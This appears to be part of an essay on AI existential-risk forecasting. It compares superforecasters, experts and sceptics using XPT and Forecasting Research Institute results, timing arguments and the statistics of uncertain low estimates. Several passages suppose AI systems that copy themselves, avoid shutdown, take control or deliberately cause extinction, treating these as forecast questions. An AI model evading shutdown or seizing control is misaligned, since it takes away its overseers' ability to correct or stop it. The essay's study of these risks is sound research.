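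If AGI is a state risk, an earlier arrival adds years of exposure. With the same yearly risk, the total risk by 2100 would be about 0.5% if AGI arrived in 2075, half the figure for arrival in 2050. The simple formula doesn't capture this effect because it holds *c* constant. If AGI is a step risk, an earlier arrival mostly brings the same danger forward. The contrast between the groups is less clear on a related question about AI that made the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year. On that question, the experts' median rose from 3% by 2100 to 5% by 2200.

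### When less preparation means more danger

Lost preparation time could raise the conditional risk too. As an illustration, suppose that AGI will certainly arrive in either 2035 or 2060. Arrival in 2035 carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and arrival in 2060 carries a 4% risk because people have had 25 more years to get ready. Someone who thinks 2035 is 20% likely has a total risk estimate of

$$0.2 \times 10\% + 0.8 \times 4\% = 5.2\%.$$

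If AI progress persuades them that 2035 is 80% likely, it becomes

$$0.8 \times 10\% + 0.2 \times 4\% = 8.8\%.$$

AGI was certain to arrive in this example, so the whole increase comes from having less time to prepare. If the 4% and 10% were swapped, making early arrival safer, the same news would lower the estimate from 8.8% to 5.2%. The timing argument therefore requires a reason to think that early arrival is worse.

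In their written explanations, several XPT teams argued that safety research was already advancing more slowly than AI. They also thought companies might invest too little in safety research, partly because risks from AI sound strange. If progress was abrupt, they added, people might get only a few attempts to make AI safe. Other participants expected regulation to reduce the risk, and regulation takes time. But some teams pointed out that AI systems might help with safety research.

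Anthropic's 2023 statement of its views on AI safety made a related argument that some of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. If so, an extra decade with weak models would help safety research less than it seems. The important interval is between the first models good enough to study and the first dangerous ones. If that interval is four years whether AGI arrives in 2035 or 2060, the earlier date adds little risk, but if faster progress shrinks it to one year, the increase could be severe. A forecaster who expected both kinds of model too late by the same amount would have no reason to change *c* for this reason alone.

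In a 2023 essay on OpenAI's plans, the company's head, Sam Altman, gave another reason to prefer an early arrival. If the discovery of how to build AGI comes late, the world will already have a large stock of computing power, and researchers could immediately run the new system on an enormous scale. An earlier discovery would leave less spare computing power, so AI might improve more gradually and give people time to adapt. Altman also thought that companies and governments could coordinate more easily if AGI came soon.

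The argument about computing power is stronger if AGI arrives early because researchers find better methods, since the stock of chips will then be smaller than it would have been later. If AGI arrives early because companies bought far more chips than forecasters expected, there may be no such advantage. Success might also lead companies to build chips faster, so the shortage that keeps progress gradual could be brief.

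### How forecasters judge an early arrival

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran what it calls an adversarial collaboration with 11 sceptics and 11 worried experts, which also produced evidence on whether early arrival is bad news. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the participants' forecasts and reasons in detail.

One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. It has never grown nearly that fast, and doing so would probably require extremely capable AI. The worried group's median probability was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%. If such growth happened, ten of the 22 participants would raise their estimate of existential risk from AI, eight would lower it and four would leave it unchanged. Some thought it would show that people had learned to control powerful AI, while others saw it as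 a sign that dangerous AI was close.

Participants were therefore almost evenly divided on whether this sign of early, powerful AI was bad news. But the question favours the optimistic answer, because the economy can grow by 15% only if AI has not already destroyed it. Even someone who considers early AGI very dangerous could be reassured that the world had survived it long enough to become rich.

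Members of the worried group also disagreed about how the risk would change if an evaluator found that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, a finding that would raise the sceptics' estimate tenfold. One, whose baseline estimate was 35%, would add ten percentage points because the finding would show that AI was arriving sooner. Another thought it would bring danger closer but also make an adequate government response more likely, and could not say which effect was larger.

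The project offered a small example of such a response. It ran in April and May, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, one of the largest advances of that period. Six of the 11 worried participants lowered their risk estimates during the project, and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public were taking the danger more seriously. An unexpectedly capable model can lead people to prepare faster, which partly makes up for the lost time. But three people are not much evidence, and people may pay more attention to the danger without managing to reduce it.

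Much larger surveys of AI researchers show how risk estimates change when expected dates move. In 2022 and again in 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences, receiving 738 and then 2,778 responses. In 2022, the combined forecast was an even chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2060. In 2023, that date was 2047. The forecast date for the automation of all occupations moved further, from 2164 to 2116.

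The median probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in both years. The share who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

This result is less surprising given the question, which told researchers to assume that such machines would exist at some point and gave no deadline. They were therefore estimating conditional risk, and a higher chance of early arrival should have changed their answers only if they thought less preparation meant more danger. Either most of them didn't think so, or good news about safety offset the effect, or they never connected the two questions. The respondents also differed, because the first survey covered authors from two conferences and the second added several more conferences and a journal. Still, if the timing argument described how AI researchers think, a shift of 13 years should have had some visible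 effect on the risk estimates in the larger survey.

### Sceptics who already expect powerful AI

The adversarial collaboration shows most clearly why earlier dates might barely change a sceptic's risk estimate. Its participants defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds people's cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic gave such AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, slightly higher than the worried group's 88%. By the formula above, being certain that it would arrive by then could raise the sceptics' estimate of existential catastrophe only from 0.12% to about 0.13%.

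But the two groups disagreed about what would happen next. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen. The sceptics expected many important tasks to keep needing people, much as driverless cars still struggle with unusual situations. They also thought physical skills would lag behind intellectual ones, and that people might decide not to use powerful AI widely or find it too expensive.

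The difference in timing also appears in their forecasts for the next thousand years. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being.

| Period | Worried participants | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
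| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

The rows do not add up to the totals because each figure is a separate median. Over the whole period, the sceptics were almost as pessimistic as the worried group. One sceptic wrote that their view of the risk "would be substantially different" for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

This makes the timing argument much stronger than it appears from the 90% figure. If the dangers that the sceptics expect in the 22nd century come a hundred years earlier, and they are otherwise right about them, their estimate for this century should rise from 7.6% to roughly 20%. The sceptics would have to be wrong about how long powerful AI takes to become dominant, which benchmark results measure only indirectly. Someone who underpredicted AI's mathematics score might also be wrong about that delay, but the score alone doesn't show it.

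Timing explains less of the disagreement about extinction. The worried group put the chance that AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100 at 12%, and the sceptics at 0.02%. The sceptics argued that killing every human is extremely difficult, since many people live in remote places, and that few goals an AI might have would require it. For the death of more than 60% of humanity, the sceptics' median was 1% and the worried group's was 32%, so the difficulty of killing the last survivors explains only part of the gap.

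### What near-term questions could settle

Participants and researchers suggested about 250 questions whose answers might change people's minds by 2030, and the institute turned the most promising into forecasts. The table gives the median estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 with and without each event. The researchers calculated the "no" figures from participants' other answers.

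| Event by 2030 | Worried: yes | Worried: no | Sceptics: yes | Sceptics: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves new mathematics problems | 20% | 23.8% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| AI becomes 100 times more efficient within a month | 32% | 23.1% | 0.30% | 0.10% |
| Evaluator finds AI can spread and avoid shutdown | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 28% | 16.7% | 1% | 0.02% |
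| Leading safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 6% | 32.4% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

The most informative question for each group was whether people who already agreed with them would change their minds. The worried participants would lower their risk estimate to 6% if at least three of five named safety researchers halved their own estimates, but the median sceptic's estimate would not change.

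The question about the evaluator's finding was expected to bring the groups closest together, mostly because worried participants would lower their estimates if there were no such finding. Rosenberg and colleagues compared every sceptic with every worried participant. In the typical pair, the sceptic's estimate was 0.2% and the worried participant's was 22.9%. If an evaluator reported those abilities, the worried participant would go up to 30.5% and the sceptic would barely move, widening their gap. If nobody reported them by the end of 2030, the worried participant would go down to 19.4%. The pair considered this second outcome more likely, so on average they expected their gap to shrink, but only by the one percentage point or so that Karger described, about 5% of the total. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* concludes that differences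 about the years before 2030 explain little of the disagreement about 2100.

The mathematics question is the most relevant to the record of underprediction. In 2023, the worried group gave AI a 10% chance of solving new mathematics problems by 2030, and the sceptics gave it 20%. Neither group thought success would make much difference to the risk, and the worried group's median risk estimate was slightly lower if AI succeeded. Participants spent no more than ten minutes on this forecast, so small differences in the estimates mean little. But people who had thought about AI risk for weeks did not regard a mathematical breakthrough as a warning, even though they considered one unlikely.

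Sceptics might react differently to many surprises at once. The researchers asked about each event separately, so their results don't show what a sceptic would conclude if AI solved famous mathematical problems, became far more efficient and learned to avoid shutdown within a few years. There is also some evidence that people predict their own reactions poorly. The worried participants had generally expected new AI policies to barely change their risk estimates, but within weeks, when governments began to take notice, several lowered their estimates.

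## Whether the same mistakes lower risk estimates

The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration already expected powerful AI this century. Their risk estimates are low mostly because of what they think such AI would do and how slowly they think it would come to dominate. According to the shared-error argument, the habits that led forecasters to underpredict AI progress may have distorted this judgment too. Whether they did depends on the habits, because some causes of underprediction would not affect an estimate of extinction risk.

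### What made the forecasts late

Some forecasters started from the latest score they had seen and adjusted too little. In the survey about 2025, several people seem to have started from a score of 55% on SWE-bench Verified, although o3 had already reached about 72%. Epoch AI thinks this happened because AI Digest took several weeks to update the number it showed them.

Extinction has no current score for forecasters to anchor on, but they can anchor on other people's estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suggest that the XPT's published medians could anchor forecasts in later tournaments. An anchor can raise or lower an estimate. Members of the public cut their median from 2% to one in 30 million after seeing only a list of rare events. Anchoring therefore makes risk estimates less reliable, but not necessarily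 too low.

In the first stage of the XPT, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. Steinhardt attributed this to their missing Minerva's score of 50.3%, which they had not foreseen and which Google published close to their deadline. By the final stage they had raised their MATH forecasts considerably, but their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 had fallen from 0.5% to 0.38%. Debate and other news could have lowered that estimate. But if ignorance of AI progress had been keeping it low, learning about such a large advance should have raised it.

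Missed news probably matters more for estimates of specific dangers in the next few years. The biosecurity experts said a high score on the virology test would raise their estimate for 2028 fivefold, so an expert who had not heard about the score would estimate too low a risk.

People also tend to assume that what is hard for them is hard for machines. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster who gave his reasoning to Reynolds, tried to avoid this mistake when he forecast the Millennium problems. He had in mind Moravec's paradox, the observation that AI can excel at things people find very hard, such as complex calculations, and be surprisingly bad at things they find trivial, such as moving objects. Some respondents to the 2025 survey made this mistake when they gave low forecasts for Cybench because its hacking tasks looked hard.

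Estimates of extinction risk also depend on judgments of difficulty, and many sceptics think that killing every human would be extremely hard. They may be underrating AI in the same way if they mean that a plan would be hard to devise. If they mean that people in remote places would be hard to reach, Moravec's paradox supports them, because AI may be much worse at physical work than its exam scores suggest.

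The exact terms of a question can lower a forecast even if nobody misjudges AI, as the Clay Institute's two-year wait probably did. This can also happen with questions about extinction. In the adversarial collaboration, an existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought this covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes they expected from AI. In the rest, they expected AI to take control but leave many people alive and the economy growing. Someone with that view could correctly give a fairly low number and still be very worried, so it would be a mistake to read the number as a measure of all the danger.

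That leaves the habit of expecting little change, which people justify with base rates (how often similar things have happened before). Mayland noted that mathematicians had worked on the Millennium problems for roughly a century on average and had solved only one. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, found that many others in the XPT suspected recent progress was just hype. He explains, in a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, that anyone who followed AI through news headlines would have seen 75 years of exaggeration, with human-level AI always about 30 years away. Sceptics also remembered that the internet had added less to economic growth than people predicted.

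Relying on base rates from other technologies, or from periods when AI advanced slowly, makes a sudden advance look unlikely. It also makes human extinction look unlikely, since extinction has no precedent.

### The case from precedent

Forecasting from precedent works well for elections and wars, but it made an AI winning olympiad gold look unlikely. That failure is some reason to distrust the low probability of extinction that the same method produces.

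The XPT results fit this account. Alexander points out that superforecasters and experts gave similar answers where they had clear historical data, as with natural pandemics and global warming. They disagreed about nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants started from the precedent that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as when humans wiped out large mammals on most continents.

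*Are very low P(doom) estimates epistemically justifiable*, a written dialogue between two people who disagree about superforecasters, includes a stronger criticism. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI leads to disaster.) The critic argues that people who do well on short-range questions will predictably underestimate "black swans", rare events unlike anything in recent experience, because ignoring such events improves their scores until one occurs. If a shock has a 2% chance of happening each year, there is about a 90% chance that five years will pass without one. In that case, a forecaster who always said 0% will score better than one who correctly said 2%. A contest that lasts a few years could therefore select people who underrate shocks.

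The other participant replies that this effect would justify ignoring superforecasters on long-range questions only if people with a lot of forecasting practice were worse at such questions than people with none. The participant finds this implausible and would trust superforecasters only slightly less because of the effect. The reply is a convincing defence of superforecasters' general ability, but they could still be good at most long-range questions and underestimate the risk of unprecedented disasters.

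The defender also thinks there is evidence for low estimates. Past pandemics, wars and terrorist attacks have never come close to killing everyone. Interest rates have at times been very low, and lenders would demand higher rates if they expected the world to end soon. The critic answers that this evidence comes from a world without the technology in question, and that extrapolating from the power of chemical explosives would have ruled out nuclear weapons. The defender accepts the example but thinks such breaks in a trend are rare.

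Interest rates can be evidence against an imminent catastrophe, but they are weak evidence about the estimates in dispute. A 10% risk spread evenly over 80 years is about 0.13% a year, and ordinary economic news can move interest rates by more than that.

People also defend the low estimates by pointing to superforecasters' records. In the online discussion *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, one participant argues that everyone should revise their views on AI risk because superforecasters predict better than domain experts. Another replies that many excellent forecasters, such as the Samotsvety group, give much higher estimates. Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance that the best MATH score in 2026 would be higher than 50.3%. Its members underestimated AI progress in mathematics but still thought AI was very dangerous, which counts against the argument that the same error lowers risk estimates.

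Karger doubts that a good forecasting record settles the matter. He told Rodriguez and Harris that there is very little research on whether anyone can forecast very unlikely events accurately. If people can't tell one in a million from 1%, even the superforecasters' figures could be too high. He also warned against assuming that the true risk lies between the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates, since both groups could be wrong in the same direction.

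### Why the same caution may be right about risk

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the sceptics and the worried participants disagreed mainly about four questions: how soon AI would far surpass people in all relevant fields, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. Past underprediction of AI capabilities is evidence about the speed of AI progress, but much weaker evidence about the other three questions.

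To see how much this matters, imagine a sceptic who gives a 50% chance that AI far surpasses people by 2100. They think there is a 10% chance that such AI would have goals that led it to try to kill everyone, a 20% chance that society would then fail to stop it, and a 10% chance that it would succeed in reaching the last survivors. Their estimate of extinction risk is

$$0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.1\%.$$

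If they have only underestimated AI progress, and the first number should be 100%, the risk rises to 0.2%. But if the same habit of mind has halved all four numbers, the true figure is

$$1 \times 0.2 \times 0.4 \times 0.2 = 1.6\%,$$

sixteen times their estimate. An error that affects every step of the reasoning does far more damage than one that affects only the capability forecast.

The error may not affect every step of a risk estimate equally, because someone who expects too little of AI on tests can still be right to expect many obstacles outside them. Mayland expected AI's abilities to grow faster than their effects on the world. He therefore forecast that driverless cars would provide only 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the median expert on the LEAP panel said 7.3%. He thought the experts were giving too little weight to regulation and physical barriers. Nobody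 knows yet who is right. Superforecasters expected too much on carbon capture and on novices in the laboratory, but their forecasts were lower than the experts' and closer to the results.

Revenue is the main counterexample. AI companies' revenue depends on customers, budgets and businesses that are slow to change, but it grew much faster than respondents to the 2025 survey expected. Real-world obstacles may also protect people better against some dangers than others. Deliberately causing an epidemic requires laboratory work, but an AI system can break into computers without handling anything physical.

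### Errors that could make risk estimates too high

People worried about AI risk also have habits that could distort their estimates. In the adversarial collaboration, they were more willing than the sceptics to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, any of which could be wrong.

One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary defended the worried participants on this point, suggesting that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while sceptics can simply say that it never has. Another reader agreed that this was probably why the worried group's arguments were longer, but said this did not make them more reliable. In that reader's view, long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and failing to persuade careful people with good forecasting records is a bad sign. Others objected that the organisers had chosen these sceptics for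 their scepticism, and that several of the worried participants had equally good forecasting records.

It is also unclear which group is relying on the longer chain of conditions. According to one commenter, the worried participants began a summary of their own view by saying that human survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. The sceptics omitted this when they summarised the worried group's position. Suppose there are five independent conditions, each 50% likely. The probability of extinction is about 3% if extinction requires all five, and about 97% if survival requires all five. People who agree on how likely each condition is can therefore still reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about what happens when one isn't met.

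Narayanan and Kapoor think selection is a serious problem too. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. They then spend time with others who share the belief. The organisers of the adversarial collaboration found its worried participants through staff at Open Philanthropy and the wider effective altruism community, so the group's views reflect those of concerned people, not of AI experts in general. Selection alone doesn't show that anyone's reasons are bad, since people may join a field because they correctly saw that it matters.

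Some published answers are plainly inconsistent. *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk* (Dickens, 2025) looks at two questions from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5%. When the question specified that this would happen because people were unable to control AI, the median was 10%. Losing control is only one way for AI to cause such an outcome, so the second number should be no higher than the first. Dickens's own estimate of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 is 50%, so he is not trying to play down the danger.

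Enthusiasm about AI can also produce capability forecasts that are obviously too high. Some respondents to the 2025 survey predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, about the highest score possible by Epoch AI's calculation.

### What a shared error should look like

If the same mistake lowers forecasts of both AI progress and AI risk, people who expect slower progress should usually give lower risk estimates. The individual forecasts offer little support for this. In the XPT, accuracy had almost no correlation with risk estimates, and the most and least worried participants made similar short-run predictions. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics were twice as confident as the worried group that AI would solve new mathematics problems by 2030. Most respondents to the 2025 survey thought AI might end in disaster, but they still underpredicted revenue and OpenAI's rating for biological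 and other weapons.

The pattern looks stronger at the group level, because the XPT's superforecasters gave lower estimates than the experts for both AI progress and AI risk. But superforecasters do not always expect slower AI progress than experts do. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a LEAP result on when AI would become better at forecasting than the best people. The superforecasters' median date was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2033 for the public. Superforecasters may have given an earlier date because they know their own field well and can see how quickly AI is improving there. If so, their low forecasts elsewhere may have reflected unfamiliarity with AI research more than a general reluctance to expect change.

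Forecasters in the XPT overestimated progress in climate technology, which also counts against a general reluctance to predict rapid change. Someone who accepts the shared-error argument could narrow it to abrupt changes without precedent. The climate results don't contradict this version, since carbon capture failed to grow quickly and there was no sudden break to foresee. It also fits the pattern of agreement and disagreement that Alexander found. But the narrower version is much harder to test, because forecasters have faced only a few abrupt changes in AI, nearly all in closely related skills, and no catastrophe. It also explains superforecasters' low estimates better than it explains the differences between individuals.

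### Whether anyone should use these probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the shared-error argument at an earlier stage, because they argue that nobody currently has good enough grounds for any particular estimate of existential risk from AI, and that governments should therefore not base policy on one. They don't object in principle to giving probabilities to unique events.

Forecasters can't justify an estimate of the risk of an AI takeover with past cases, the way car insurers can for crashes, because nothing similar enough has happened. They also have no reliable theory of how AI and governments will develop. By contrast, scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects size to damage. AI forecasters therefore rely on their own judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings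 dressed up as numbers". In the XPT, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good record can't show who is right about very unlikely events. Suppose two forecasters know the exact probability of everything they are asked about. One always reports it, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. The second forecaster could overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be confident of detecting the difference between the two forecasters' scores under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

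Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions and hardly any of the events are rare. If both answered the same questions, all about events less than 1% likely, roughly a thousand questions would be enough under the first rule. But only 38 XPT questions had been resolved by mid-2025, and many of those were not about rare events, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right on this point in practice.

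If they are right about the rest as well, a bad forecast of a MATH score is almost no evidence about an extinction estimate. They accept that skill at predicting AI milestones is evidence of skill at predicting further ones. They also think risk estimates are more likely to be too high than too low, partly because of selection and partly because of how forecasting contests work. Under Metaculus's scoring rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens receives an infinite penalty, while one who gives 1% to something far less likely loses almost nothing. An uncertain forecaster therefore has a reason to choose the higher end of their range.

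Narayanan and Kapoor mention that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but find these less persuasive and leave them out. They argue that people who want to restrict AI development should have to justify their risk estimates, because restrictions limit other people's freedom. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and still do some good if the risk is negligible.

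A reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in the essay's claims that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. The reader thought that policies should help whether the risk is high or negligible. This criticism is fair, because a lack of good estimates is no reason to plan only for a low risk. But it doesn't show that restrictions are justified, which depends on their drawbacks and on whether they would work.

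Even a low estimate can justify precautions. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Narayanan and Kapoor worry that this reasoning can go too far, since a large enough loss makes even a tiny probability seem to justify drastic action. They compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Whether doubt about a low estimate should raise it therefore matters a great deal to anyone weighing the benefits and drawbacks of precautions.

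### How doubt changes a low estimate

Suppose a forecaster's best guess is that the risk is 0.1%. They give a 50% chance that this figure is right, a 25% chance that the true risk is lower and a 25% chance that it is higher. The table shows what happens as the lower and higher figures move further apart.

| Possible error | Lower figure | Best guess | Higher figure | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
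| Ten times too high or too low | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.30% |
| A hundred times too high or too low | 0.001% | 0.1% | 10% | 2.55% |

The median is 0.1% in every row, but the mean rises more than 25-fold. This is because lowering a risk of 0.1% can remove at most 0.1 percentage points, while raising it a hundredfold adds almost 10. The forecaster should use the mean as their probability, because if they drew one of the three figures at random, with the stated chances, and the disaster then happened with that probability, it would happen 2.55% of the time.

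Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argues instead that means are misleading when someone's uncertainty spans several powers of ten. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI is about 1.6%, and he stresses that the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. Commenters questioned his use of the geometric mean, which averages ratios and would give 0.1% in every row of the table. The geometric mean can be sensible for combining different people's forecasts, because one extreme answer affects it less. But when one person is estimating the chance of a disaster, it leaves out most of the danger that comes from the possibility of a large error.

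Greater uncertainty doesn't always raise a risk estimate. A forecaster's estimate of 0.1% may already be the mean of several possible values, such as a 10% chance that the risk is 1% and a 90% chance that it is practically zero. If they later decide there is a 1% chance that the risk is 10% and a 99% chance that it is practically zero, the range of possible values is wider but the mean is still 0.1%. If their new doubts are all about whether the danger is real, the mean should fall. Someone whose estimate is close to 50% has about as much room to move down as up, so wider uncertainty may barely change their estimate.

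If the superforecasters had already allowed for their own mistakes when they gave 0.38%, raising that figure because forecasters are fallible counts the same doubt twice. If they hadn't, their errors on AI and climate technology are a reason to allow for a larger mistake about extinction, but those errors don't show how high the risk might be. For example, if the higher figure in the last row of the table were 2% instead of 10%, the mean would be only 0.55%.
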